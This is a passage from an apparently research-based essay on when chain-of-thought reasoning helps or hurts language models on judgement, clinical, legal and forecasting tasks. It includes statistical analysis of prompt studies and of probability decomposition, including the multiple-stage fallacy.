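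The results matched the predictions well. Steps lowered the scores of all six models tested on faces, though one of those drops could be chance. They also lowered the scores of seven of the eight models that tried the grammar task with and without steps. The most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, is less convincing. It compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, with GPT-4o answering directly, so it combines the effect of reasoning with other differences between the two models.

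The vehicle task shows most clearly what went wrong. After 15 passes with steps, GPT-4o still got only about eight of the ten vehicles right, which is the score for following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. Its prompt contained the correct answers as feedback from earlier passes. When Liu and colleagues told the model to match licence plates, it did as well with steps as without. The model could use the exact information, but without that instruction it used the steps to search for a general rule.

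The apartment task is the closest of the six to an ordinary decision, and most of the models did better on it with written steps. But Liu and colleagues built the answer key by asking GPT-4o to score each statement from −5 to 5 and averaging the scores for each apartment. The models' written reasoning turned the choice into a sum, which matched how the key was made. Someone choosing a real apartment has no agreed scores to add, so the result is better evidence about adding up considerations than about deciding how much each one should count.

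Losses this large are unusual. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, and none had as large an average loss as their own six tasks. Their work helps to identify tasks where steps are risky, but not to estimate how common such tasks are.

### What has changed with newer models

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested eight models on 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. These are not judgement tasks, but the report measures what "Think step by step" adds for models from different generations.

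Among the five models without built-in reasoning, the instruction raised average accuracy by 4.4 to 13.5 points, though the 4.4-point gain was not statistically significant. It also made some of them less reliable. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 points, even though its average rose. A small increase in careless errors can cause this. A model that gets an easy question right 99.9% of the time has a 98% chance of answering it correctly 25 times in a row, but at 99% the chance is only 78%. Taking the majority answer from many attempts would remove most of these errors, so they matter more to someone who asks only once.

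The instruction had little effect on the accuracy of the three reasoning models. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers took 20% to 80% longer. These models were already reasoning under the direct prompt, so the results don't show whether the reasoning itself helps.

Studies that compare thinking with non-thinking models come closer to answering that. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models did better on four of six benchmarks, and on several demanding ones they often did so by recovering from a mistake. This adds to the notebook explanation, since a model can also go back and correct what it has written, but only if it detects the mistake. A wrong subtotal may lead to an impossible result later, while overrating a piece of evidence in a forecast produces a probability that looks as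 reasonable as any other.

Longer reasoning also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If each step has a 2% chance of a mistake and the model never corrects one, a 20-step chain is free of mistakes only 67% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews evidence that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Accumulated mistakes are one possible explanation for the fall, though the paper puts more weight on limits in how well models attend to what they have already written.

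Results are mixed for judgements about what people feel, mean or believe. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking helped models label fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but on simpler questions, such as whether a review is positive, it made results worse in 36% to 57% of comparisons. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker meant socially but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer to a trick question. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more errors on questions about what other people know or believe, and that limiting it helped.

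The emotion result counts against a strict version of the notebook explanation, because telling annoyance from disapproval involves no calculation. Perhaps the steps help by making the model compare many similar labels before choosing one, which would still be bookkeeping, but much looser than arithmetic.

### Medical records

In the largest clinical comparison, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real medical text in nine languages. They compared a prompt that asked for the answer alone with one that asked for steps first. Asking for steps lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3, and weaker models generally lost more. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point.

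To check whether long reasoning was just a sign of a hard case, Wu and colleagues also sorted cases by reasoning length and compared the step-by-step and direct prompts on the same cases. For GPT-4o, the loss from step-by-step prompting grew from about 5% for the shortest reasoning to about 15% for the longest, while scores with the direct prompt fell much less. The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record.

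For three harder tasks, two on diagnosis and one on predicting whether a patient would die, another model checked the reasoning for errors. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's answers and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. A clinician who checked a sample agreed with at least 97% of the errors it flagged. Some of the reasoning treated a patient's past illness as a current one.

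Unlike these error counts, the headline result mostly reflects tasks that don't test judgement. Many of the 87 tasks involve extracting names and dates from a record or summarising it, and the average combines accuracy with measures of how closely the wording matches a reference text. A model can lose points on those tasks because writing out its reasoning leads it away from the required format. Some models also failed to give a valid answer in more than 10% of cases when they wrote steps. The study is strong evidence against asking for steps on every clinical task, but weaker evidence about how steps affect diagnosis.

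### Legal decisions

In law, the effect of written steps depends heavily on the task. Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, tested nine models, most of them small. Steps raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5% at judging whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. But steps lowered average accuracy from 53.7% to 37.7% at picking which of five legal holdings a court opinion was citing.

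The results by model suggest that the difference between contract and precedent questions reflects whether models gave readable answers, rather than whether the questions called for logic or recognition. On one of the three samples of contract questions, Nemotron-9B gained 43.8 points with written steps, largely because it often failed to give a readable answer without them. The other eight models gained about 3 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing. Vaddi suspects that most models lost track of the answer format while reasoning about the precedent questions, and a limit of 512 tokens may have cut some of them off. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Vaddi thinks kept to the format, gained 19.2 points on those questions.

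The choice of steps matters too. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions. Legal experts wrote out the order in which to analyse a case, from how the inside information arose to the penalty. When models followed this order, GPT-4o's score for legal reasoning rose from 68.5 to 89.0, but scores fell for five of the seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, which dropped from 94.8 to 62.7. Experts who read the outputs found that the imposed order led reasoning models to misapply the law and invent content.

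The baseline prompt in that study also asked for a full chain of reasoning, so the study compares an expert's steps with the model's own. DeepSeek-R1 also graded the answers and may have favoured its usual style, although its grades matched those of legal experts 88% of the time. The study scored the quality of the argument and did not measure whether the verdicts improved.

More thorough reasoning does not guarantee more accurate predictions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 apply the European Court of Human Rights' four-step test for restrictions on free expression. With the prompt that produced the most thorough reasoning, the model predicted the court's decisions no better than always guessing the most common outcome. Across cases, the correlation between thorough reasoning and a correct prediction was 0.08, which is close to zero. The study is small,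 but its task is close to forecasting, since the model predicts what a group of people decided. Thinking usually helped in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where models compare two legal answers and choose the better one.

### A diagnosis with criteria and one without

Written steps are most likely to help when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, when there is an agreed rule for combining the results, and when the question contains the facts the model needs. They are likely to have little effect, or do some harm, when the answer depends on recognising a pattern or on how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

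Written steps should help a model apply the Jones criteria for rheumatic fever, because it has to keep track of which signs it has already counted. Diagnosing a first attack requires evidence of a recent streptococcal infection, plus either two major signs or one major and two minor ones. Arthritis in several joints is a major sign, and fever and joint pain are minor signs, but joint pain doesn't count if arthritis already does. A child with a recent infection, arthritis in several joints, joint pain and a fever therefore has one major sign and only one minor sign, which isn't enough for the diagnosis. A model working hastily could count the joint pain as well and make the diagnosis anyway. Written steps should help much less if the notes mention only "sore knees" and the model has to decide whether that means arthritis.

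The closest measured equivalent comes from law. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, described trade-secret cases as lists of factors that favour one side or the other, and set out formal rules for when a lawyer can emphasise or downplay a difference between two cases. A program worked out the correct answers. The thinking version of a large Qwen3 model applied the rules correctly 78.7% of the time, and the non-thinking version 30.0%, where random guessing would score 25%. Both versions got everything right on the easier task of listing the differences. The two versions had different training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap of nearly 49 points, but the gap is far larger than any gain in the clinical study.

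Explicit rules don't ensure that a task gains much from written steps. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Bluebook, the standard American manual of legal citation. Its accuracy was 42.2% without thinking and 47.5% with a medium amount of thinking. A likely reason is that the difficulty lies in recalling the right rule from a very long list, and writing out steps does little to help with recall.

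For diagnosis without explicit criteria, the best test is script concordance, a method from medical education. Each question describes a patient, adds new information, and asks how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. No formula gives the answer, so the score depends on agreement with an expert panel. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* used 750 such questions. GPT-4o scored 63.6% and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, although o1-preview usually does better on medical exams. This result fits the prediction, but it compares two different models rather than one model with and without steps.

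Other evidence on open-ended diagnosis is more favourable to reasoning models, but it has the same weakness. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models, which did worst at listing the possible diagnoses when information was scarce. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, all of them failed at this more than 80% of the time, and the reasoning models did somewhat better than earlier ones. The service's *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 consistently beat doctors on hard cases, including real ones from an emergency department, but nobody measured how well o1 would have done without its reasoning. Running one model on the 750 script concordance questions with its reasoning on and then off would be a much better test.

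## Step-by-step prompts tested on forecasting questions

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues gave four language models the same 100 forecasting questions under 38 prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. Many of the prompts adapt advice for human forecasters. The team included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

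### Thirty-eight prompts

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, none of them a reasoning model. The questions came from the ForecastBench benchmark and resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. Each model answered each question once under each prompt, without search or news. This made leaked answers unlikely, but it also left the models with little information to reason from. One question was whether the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport in France would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. Without the temperature for 8 December, a model can hardly improve on 50%, even with careful reasoning. Other questions gave the models more to reason about, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year.

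The control prompt asked for "a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%" in the form "Forecast: X%". The step-by-step prompt added one sentence: "Approach this question step-by-step, explaining your reasoning at each stage." The control prompt did not forbid reasoning, so some control answers may have included it. If so, the comparison would understate how useful the steps are.

Several other prompts asked for steps of a particular kind:

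- Event decomposition told the model to find the key events behind the outcome. "Estimate the probability for each event, then combine these into your final forecast."
- Time decomposition asked for a probability for each period up to the deadline, "considering how probabilities compound over time".
- The Fermi prompt told the model to break the question into smaller parts, estimate each from general knowledge and combine the estimates.
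- The Bayesian prompt asked for a prior probability and then, for each new piece of information, "an updated posterior estimate of the outcome".
- Two prompts asked for a base rate. One began with "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and the other with "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"
- Propose-evaluate-select asked for five candidate answers with reasons, an assessment of each, and a choice of the best.

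The rest included a simulated debate, a superforecaster persona and an instruction to take a deep breath.

### Changes in the Brier score

The table shows how the score changed under these prompts. Negative numbers are improvements. The main analysis used a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between language models. The simple difference is the average change from the control. The last column gives the forecasts' average distance from 50%, in percentage points.

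| Prompt | Main analysis | Simple difference | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | n/a | n/a | 13.4 |
| Out of 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 | 15.9 |
| Step-by-step | −0.011 | −0.016 | 17.2 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | −0.013 | 16.2 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | +0.002 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | +0.004 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 19.9 |
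| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.033 | +0.028 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, only two of the 37 prompts, Bayesian reasoning and propose-evaluate-select, had a statistically significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. After a correction for the number of prompts tested, neither the step-by-step gain of 0.011 nor the changes from the three decomposition prompts were significant. Forecasts scored worse with two of the three decomposition prompts.

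The simpler test gave more favourable results. Both base-rate prompts, and a prompt that asked for a guiding principle first, did significantly better than the control even after the correction. Step-by-step prompting narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.086. The base-rate prompts are a narrow form of step-by-step prompting, since the model works out a base rate before answering, and they scored about the same as the general form.

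The two columns of score changes differ by about 0.005 on nearly every prompt, always in the same direction. Most likely, the main analysis measured each prompt against the average of all the prompts, although Schoenegger and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the control. The main analysis's 37 estimates add up to −0.002, and the 18 from their second experiment add up to +0.002. Estimates measured against an average must sum to roughly zero, while estimates measured against a control would do so only by chance. If this is right, the simple difference is the better measure of a prompt's effect, and the step-by-step prompt improved the score by 0.016.

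### Bolder forecasts

The step-by-step prompt moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 17.2 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the control. The Bayesian prompt's forecasts were the furthest from 50%, at 19.9 points, and had the second-worst scores. Another prompt, as worded, offered a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, shrinking to nothing at 50%. Its forecasts averaged 16.0 points from 50%, which was less than with the step-by-step prompt.

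Whether boldness pays depends on how often the forecast is on the right side of 50%. If a forecast $p$ lies a distance $d$ from one half, its squared error is

$$(p-y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + d^2 \mp d ,$$

with a minus sign if it is on the right side and a plus sign if it is on the wrong one. A forecast of 70% has $d = 0.2$, so it scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The $d^2$ is a price that the forecaster pays either way, and the $d$ is a credit or a debit.

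The average penalty for boldness, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, was 0.036 under the control prompt, 0.053 under the step-by-step prompt and 0.063 under the Bayesian reasoning prompt. The step-by-step prompt raised this penalty by 0.017, yet the models' score improved by 0.016, so their net credit for being on the right side must have risen by about 0.033. The Bayesian prompt raised the penalty by 0.027 and worsened the score by 0.025, so the net credit rose by only 0.002.

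The control forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.22, judging from the four models' averages. Stretching them away from 50% until they were as bold as the step-by-step forecasts would have worsened that score by 0.003 to 0.005, depending on how one measures boldness. So if the step-by-step prompt's gain of 0.016 is real, it came from better separating events that happened from those that didn't, not from bolder forecasts. Stretching the control forecasts to match the Bayesian prompt's boldness would have worsened the score by 0.006 to 0.012, at most half of that prompt's actual loss. The rest must come from worse separation, perhaps because, as Schoenegger and colleagues suspect, the models were imitating Bayesian updating without really doing it.

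Bolder forecasts without a clear gain in score are therefore weak evidence that a model has become overconfident or that it has learned something by reasoning. The arithmetic above is equally consistent with both, and the Bayesian prompt shows that bolder forecasts need not mean the model has learned anything. Telling the two apart requires calibration and AUROC for each prompt, and enough questions to trust the difference.

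### What 391 forecasts can detect

The study had too few questions to settle whether steps give a small improvement. The step-by-step prompt and the control can be compared on 391 pairs of forecasts, and the difference in squared error within a pair had a standard deviation of 0.128. The standard error of the average difference is therefore

$$\frac{0.128}{\sqrt{391}} \approx 0.0065 .$$

By the usual test, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.018. If the steps improved the score by 0.011, a study of this size would have only about a 40% chance of showing a significant gain, even without a correction for testing 37 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the simple difference is an improvement of 0.003 to 0.029.

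Even this is optimistic, because it treats the 391 pairs as independent. They come from four models answering the same 100 questions, and a surprising outcome can increase all four models' errors. If the changes in error have a correlation of $\rho$ between models, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 3\rho$. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between the squared errors of different Claude and Qwen models on events after their training cutoffs. Here $\rho$ is probably lower, because subtracting the control's error removes much of the difficulty the models share.

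| Correlation between models | Standard error | Smallest effect found reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0065 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.0082 | 0.023 |
| 0.62 | 0.0109 | 0.031 |

The main analysis does not solve this problem. It allows for questions on which every prompt did better or worse than the control, but not for the possibility that one prompt makes all four models' forecasts worse on the same question.

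Detecting an effect of 0.01 would take about 1,300 independent pairs. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that the effect of prompting on accuracy is "negligible", which is stronger than their data allow. The data make a large gain, such as 0.04, unlikely, but they can't rule out a gain of 0.01, which is about what Alur and colleagues got from adding search on the full ForecastBench. The harm from the Bayesian prompt was still large enough to detect.

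### Compound prompts

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the prompts that had looked best in the simpler test. They also tried prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools and prompts from earlier forecasting research, for a total of 18. They added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and kept the same 100 questions. Reusing the questions should have favored the combined prompts, because their components had already done well on them.

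None of the 18 prompts beat the control significantly after correction. Step-by-step reasoning and a base rate had each improved the score by 0.016 on their own, so combining them might have improved it by about 0.03 if both gains were real and separate. The combination improved it by 0.007. The two prompts may lead a model to the same considerations, or luck may explain part of the original gains. Combining step-by-step reasoning with "out of 100 similar cases" improved the score by 0.016, and a long prompt containing all the successful advice for human forecasters improved it by 0.017.

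One prompt, written by a superforecaster for ForecastBench, did clearly worse in the main analysis, by 0.023. It instructs the model to state its odds, think of two or three other statements that would make the event more or less likely if they were true, give new odds for each, and settle on "all-things-considered" odds. This resembles decomposition, but the model never estimates how likely the other statements are, or what the odds would be if they were false, so it has no probabilities with which to weight the new odds. The average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while the models' averages over all the prompts ran from about 42% to 45%. Considering only cases where the other statements are true may have raised the forecasts. In the simpler comparison with the control, though, the loss was 0.016 and was not statistically significant after the correction.

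The prompts affected the reasoning models much as they did the others, and the reasoning models were no better at forecasting. Averaged over all the prompts, o1 scored 0.216 and GPT-4o scored 0.208. Both are OpenAI models whose training data ended in the same month. The models were given no news, so o1 could apply its extra reasoning only to what it had learned in training.

### Earlier tests of a reasoning prompt

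An older experiment, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 models on a larger set of 914 questions, again without news. Its direct prompt was stricter, asking for a number between 0 and 1 and adding "Do not output anything else." Its step-by-step prompt, called a scratchpad, asked the model to give reasons the answer might be no, give reasons it might be yes, weigh the two, and then give the number.

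Seven of the 14 models did better with the scratchpad, six did worse and one did the same. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, scored 0.208 without it and 0.209 with it. Claude 2.1 improved from 0.220 to 0.215 and Gemini Pro from 0.243 to 0.230, while Llama 2 13B worsened from 0.226 to 0.268, which is worse than always saying 50%. The average over all 14 models improved from 0.247 to 0.243, but without the smallest Llama model, whose direct forecasts were very poor, the scratchpad made the average slightly worse.

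The wording of the direct prompt mattered more than the steps did. Halawi and colleagues first tested five direct prompts on 200 other questions, and the average scores ranged from 0.246 to 0.279. Anyone using the worst of the five as a baseline could easily have reported a large benefit from reasoning. The four candidate scratchpads had similar scores, so Halawi and colleagues chose the one with the lowest refusal rate.

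They then built a full forecasting system and tested it with parts removed. The system searched for news, used the best reasoning prompts out of 15 candidates, and included a version of GPT-4 trained on reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. Its Brier score was 0.179. Without the trained model the score was 0.186, and without the news as well it was 0.206. That last version still used the chosen reasoning prompts, but it beat the simple direct prompt by only 0.002, while adding the news improved the score by 0.020.

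*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for the scratchpad, although the gain may come from arithmetic. It tested 17 models with a direct prompt and with a longer, step-by-step scratchpad prompt from Halawi and colleagues. In some runs, the models also received the crowd's current forecast or the latest relevant figure. With that information, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the full set of 1,000 questions improved from 0.143 with the direct prompt to 0.123 with the scratchpad. The confidence intervals do not overlap, and 0.020 is a very large gain for a change of prompt.

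But half of those questions were combinations of two others. For each pair, the model had to give the probability that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. Someone who gives two unrelated events 60% and 30% has to multiply to get 18% for both, and the four answers have to add up to 100%. Writing out the steps helps with this kind of arithmetic. On the 200 ordinary questions that human forecasters also answered, the gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank to 0.009 (its score went from 0.131 to 0.122), with wide and overlapping intervals.

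GPT-4 Turbo did better with steps on the full set, scoring 0.126, while its direct prompt missed the top ten and so scored 0.143 or worse. On the 200 ordinary questions it did better with the direct prompt, scoring 0.128, while the scratchpad missed the top ten and so scored 0.137 or worse. The most likely reason is that the steps helped with combining probabilities but not with estimating them. The market questions are also an awkward test, because Karger and colleagues scored the unresolved ones by agreement with the crowd, whose forecast was already in the prompt.

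### An automated search for better prompts

People may be bad at writing prompts for forecasting, so Metaculus tried having a program write them. *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (Wilson, 2025) describes the evolutionary search it used. A model wrote 25 prompts, tested them on 112 questions with recent news, and altered or combined the five best to make 25 more, repeating this until it had tested 100. The best prompts were then tested on 230 new questions.

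The search started from a prompt that was already step-by-step. It asked for the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, one scenario leading to no and one leading to yes, and it included a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The search therefore compared ways of reasoning with one another, not with answering directly.

Wilson scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale that treats the crowd's forecast as the true probability. Always saying 50% would score 0, and copying the crowd would score 38.8.

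| Model | Starting prompt | Best prompts found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 and 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 and 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 and 18.1 |

The weakest model gained the most, and the only reasoning model in the table gained nothing. The prompts that the search found for GPT-4.1 also helped OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, but did worse than the starting prompt on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. If the prompts had improved how models weigh evidence in general, they would probably have helped models from other companies too.

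The gain for GPT-4.1 disappeared when its forecasts were scored against real outcomes. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, over about 350 questions in a live tournament in autumn 2025, the improved prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the old one 4.71. Metaculus lists several possible reasons, including that the crowd forecasts were out of date and that the search tested single forecasts while the live bots averaged several. Because the search rewarded agreement with the crowd, it may also have found prompts that made GPT-4.1 sound more like the crowd.

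Two smaller findings are consistent with the 38-prompt study. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their names did worse than others in both rounds of Metaculus' prompt research, although the samples were small. In a survey of people who built forecasting bots for the same tournament, 40% of the 15 highest scorers said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. Good bot-builders probably do many things well, so base rates may explain only part of their success.

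### Reasoning switched on and off

The prompts above matter less now that the leading models reason without being told to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a result that would have seemed unlikely when Schoenegger and colleagues collected their forecasts. But today's models also have more and newer training data and better search than the models of 2024, so we can't tell from their success how much the reasoning contributes.

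Comparisons between models from the same company remove some of these differences. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, gave 12 models the same news summaries for 334 Metaculus questions and averaged five forecasts from each. Two pairs have matching training cutoffs:

| Company | Without built-in reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.151 | o3: 0.136 |
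| DeepSeek | V3: 0.176 | R1: 0.191 |

OpenAI's reasoning model was better by 0.015 and DeepSeek's was worse by 0.015. Each score has a standard error of about 0.01, so neither gap means much by itself, and together they don't support a general rule. Lu also told every model to think about what might move the forecast up or down, so the test compares trained reasoning with prompted reasoning and includes no direct answers. An OpenAI reasoning model also did better in an earlier Metaculus tournament. Metaculus ran four bots that differed only in their language model, and o1-preview averaged 6.6 points against other bots while GPT-4o averaged 1.3, though the intervals again overlapped.

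*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on predicting which research ideas will succeed, comes closest to testing a model with reasoning turned on and off. It compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 and found that thinking raised accuracy by about 5 points. GPT-5 became more accurate as its thinking budget went from low to medium to high, with smaller gains each time. For Llama 3.1, which was not trained in long reasoning, a step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps models that have learned to do it, and that a prompt alone may not help.

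On a second set of ideas, reasoning raised Llama 3.1's score from 12.8% to 36.3% and Qwen3's from 2.7% to 20.1%. Bad judgement alone would not explain a score as low as 2.7% on a task of comparing ideas, so part of the gain probably came from reasoning making more answers usable. Training closed most of the gap between answering directly and reasoning first. A small Qwen3 model trained to answer directly scored 63.4%, while versions trained to reason first scored between 56.5% and 67.5%, depending on the method.

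These accuracies don't reflect how confident the model was. None of these comparisons scores one current model's probabilities against real events with its reasoning switched on and off. Comparing a reasoning model's usual forecasts with its forced answers would come close to such a test, and about 1,300 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01.

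## The arithmetic of splitting a probability into parts

A forecaster who splits a question into parts has to recombine the answers, and the most common way of doing so compounds the errors in them. This may be why two of the three decomposition prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested had slightly worse Brier scores, although differences that small could be due to chance.

### Multiplying steps and averaging over scenarios

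The chain rule applies when several things must all happen. For three events,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B) ,$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ if $A$ happens. Suppose a bill becomes law only if it leaves committee, passes the lower house, passes the upper house, survives negotiations between the two, and gets a signature. A forecaster who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier steps succeed, should give the law a chance of $0.9^5$, or 59%.

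The law of total probability applies when an event could happen under several scenarios. If the scenarios $B_i$ do not overlap and cover every possibility, then

$$P(A) = \sum_i P(A \mid B_i)\,P(B_i) .$$

The 8.6% chance of Frontier Airlines filing for bankruptcy was calculated with this rule from invented figures. The two scenarios were that the airline kept enough cash and that it ran short.

Both rules are theorems, so applying them adds no error. If a forecaster's direct answer differs from the recombined one, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, but the rules don't show which.

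### How errors in the parts reach the whole

A second forecaster, who gives each of the bill's five steps an 80% chance, calculates a 33% chance that the bill becomes law. The two forecasters differ by ten points on each step and by 26 points on the final probability, though neither's estimate for any single step would look unreasonable.

Logarithms show how this happens in general, because they turn the product into a sum. Let $p_i$ be the best probability that the evidence supports for step $i$, and write the forecaster's estimate as $\hat{p}_i = p_i e^{\varepsilon_i}$. An $\varepsilon_i$ of 0.1 means an estimate about 10% too high. Then

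$$\log \hat{P} = \log P + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i .$$

If the errors are independent and average zero, and each has variance $s^2$, their variances add, so the error in the logarithm of the product has variance $ns^2$. Let $S^2$ be the corresponding variance when the forecaster judges the whole question directly. The product is the better estimate only if

$$ns^2 < S^2 , \quad \text{that is,} \quad s < \frac{S}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

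With five steps, the typical error on each has to be less than 45% of the typical error on the whole.

When one person judges every step, the errors are probably not independent. Someone who misjudges the government's majority will misjudge both votes on the bill in the same direction. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the simplest case, in which two components are each 20% too high and their product is therefore 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If the errors have a positive correlation of $\rho$, the variance becomes $ns^2[1+(n-1)\rho]$, and the requirement for five steps gets harder to meet.

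| Correlation between errors | Largest error per step at which five steps beat a direct judgement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% of the direct error |
| 0.5 | 26% of the direct error |
| 1 | 20% of the direct error |

A forecaster can overstate a 95% chance by at most five points but can understate it by far more, so random errors on likely steps also tend to lower the product of the probabilities.

Averaging over scenarios is more forgiving. Write $w_i$ for the true probability of scenario $i$ and $p_i$ for the chance of the event in that scenario. If the forecaster's figures are off by $d_i$ and $e_i$ respectively, then, leaving out products of two errors,

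$$\hat{P} - P \approx \sum_i w_i e_i + \sum_i d_i p_i .$$

The first sum is an average of errors. With $n$ equally likely scenarios and independent errors of variance $s^2$, now measured in probability points, its variance is $s^2/n$. If the forecaster knows the weights, averaging therefore beats a direct judgement whenever $s < S\sqrt{n}$, so splitting can help even when each part is harder to judge than the whole. Averaging does not reduce shared errors, but it does not increase them either. If every conditional probability is five points too high, the answer is also five points too high.

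Averaging can go wrong in the second sum. The weights must add up to one, so too much weight on one scenario means too little on another, and the error is larger when the chance of a filing differs more between the scenarios. If Frontier's chance of running short of cash is 20% rather than 10%, the forecast rises from 8.6% to 13.2%. Keeping that chance at 10% but raising the chance of a filing in that scenario from 50% to 70% adds only two percentage points. The forecaster should therefore spend more effort on estimating the probability of a cash shortage than on estimating what would follow from it.

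Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula of this kind for random error. An analyst could use it to predict from the component judgements whether splitting would make an estimate more or less consistent. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) later examined how many scenarios to use. Extra scenarios spread the errors over more judgements, but each scenario also needs a weight, and forecasters may find a narrow scenario hard to imagine.

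### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver's article listed six stages that Trump had to survive, and according to the wiki article *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*).

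In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast as an example of a general mistake. Trump had passed four of the six stages by then. A 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given Trump a 25% chance overall, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky mainly objects that Silver had probably judged the later stages as they looked in August, instead of asking how they would look if Trump had already passed the earlier ones.

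A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that Trump is a weak one, who passes each with probability 40%. Seen from the start, every stage has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, just as in Silver's list. But the chance of passing all six is

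$$0.2 \times 0.9^6 + 0.8 \times 0.4^6 \approx 0.11 ,$$

seven times the product of the six halves. Each success makes it more likely that Trump is the strong candidate, so the correct conditional probabilities climb from 50% at the first stage to 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets said.

The chain rule gives the right answer here as long as the forecaster uses those rising numbers, but they are hard to estimate in August. Yudkowsky doubts that people who imagine a run of surprising victories change their minds as much as people who witness one. In the extract printed by Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver's argument for a late stage was that the party would go to great lengths to stop a candidate so unsuited to it. But if Trump had reached that stage, his success would already be a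 reason to doubt that the party could stop him.

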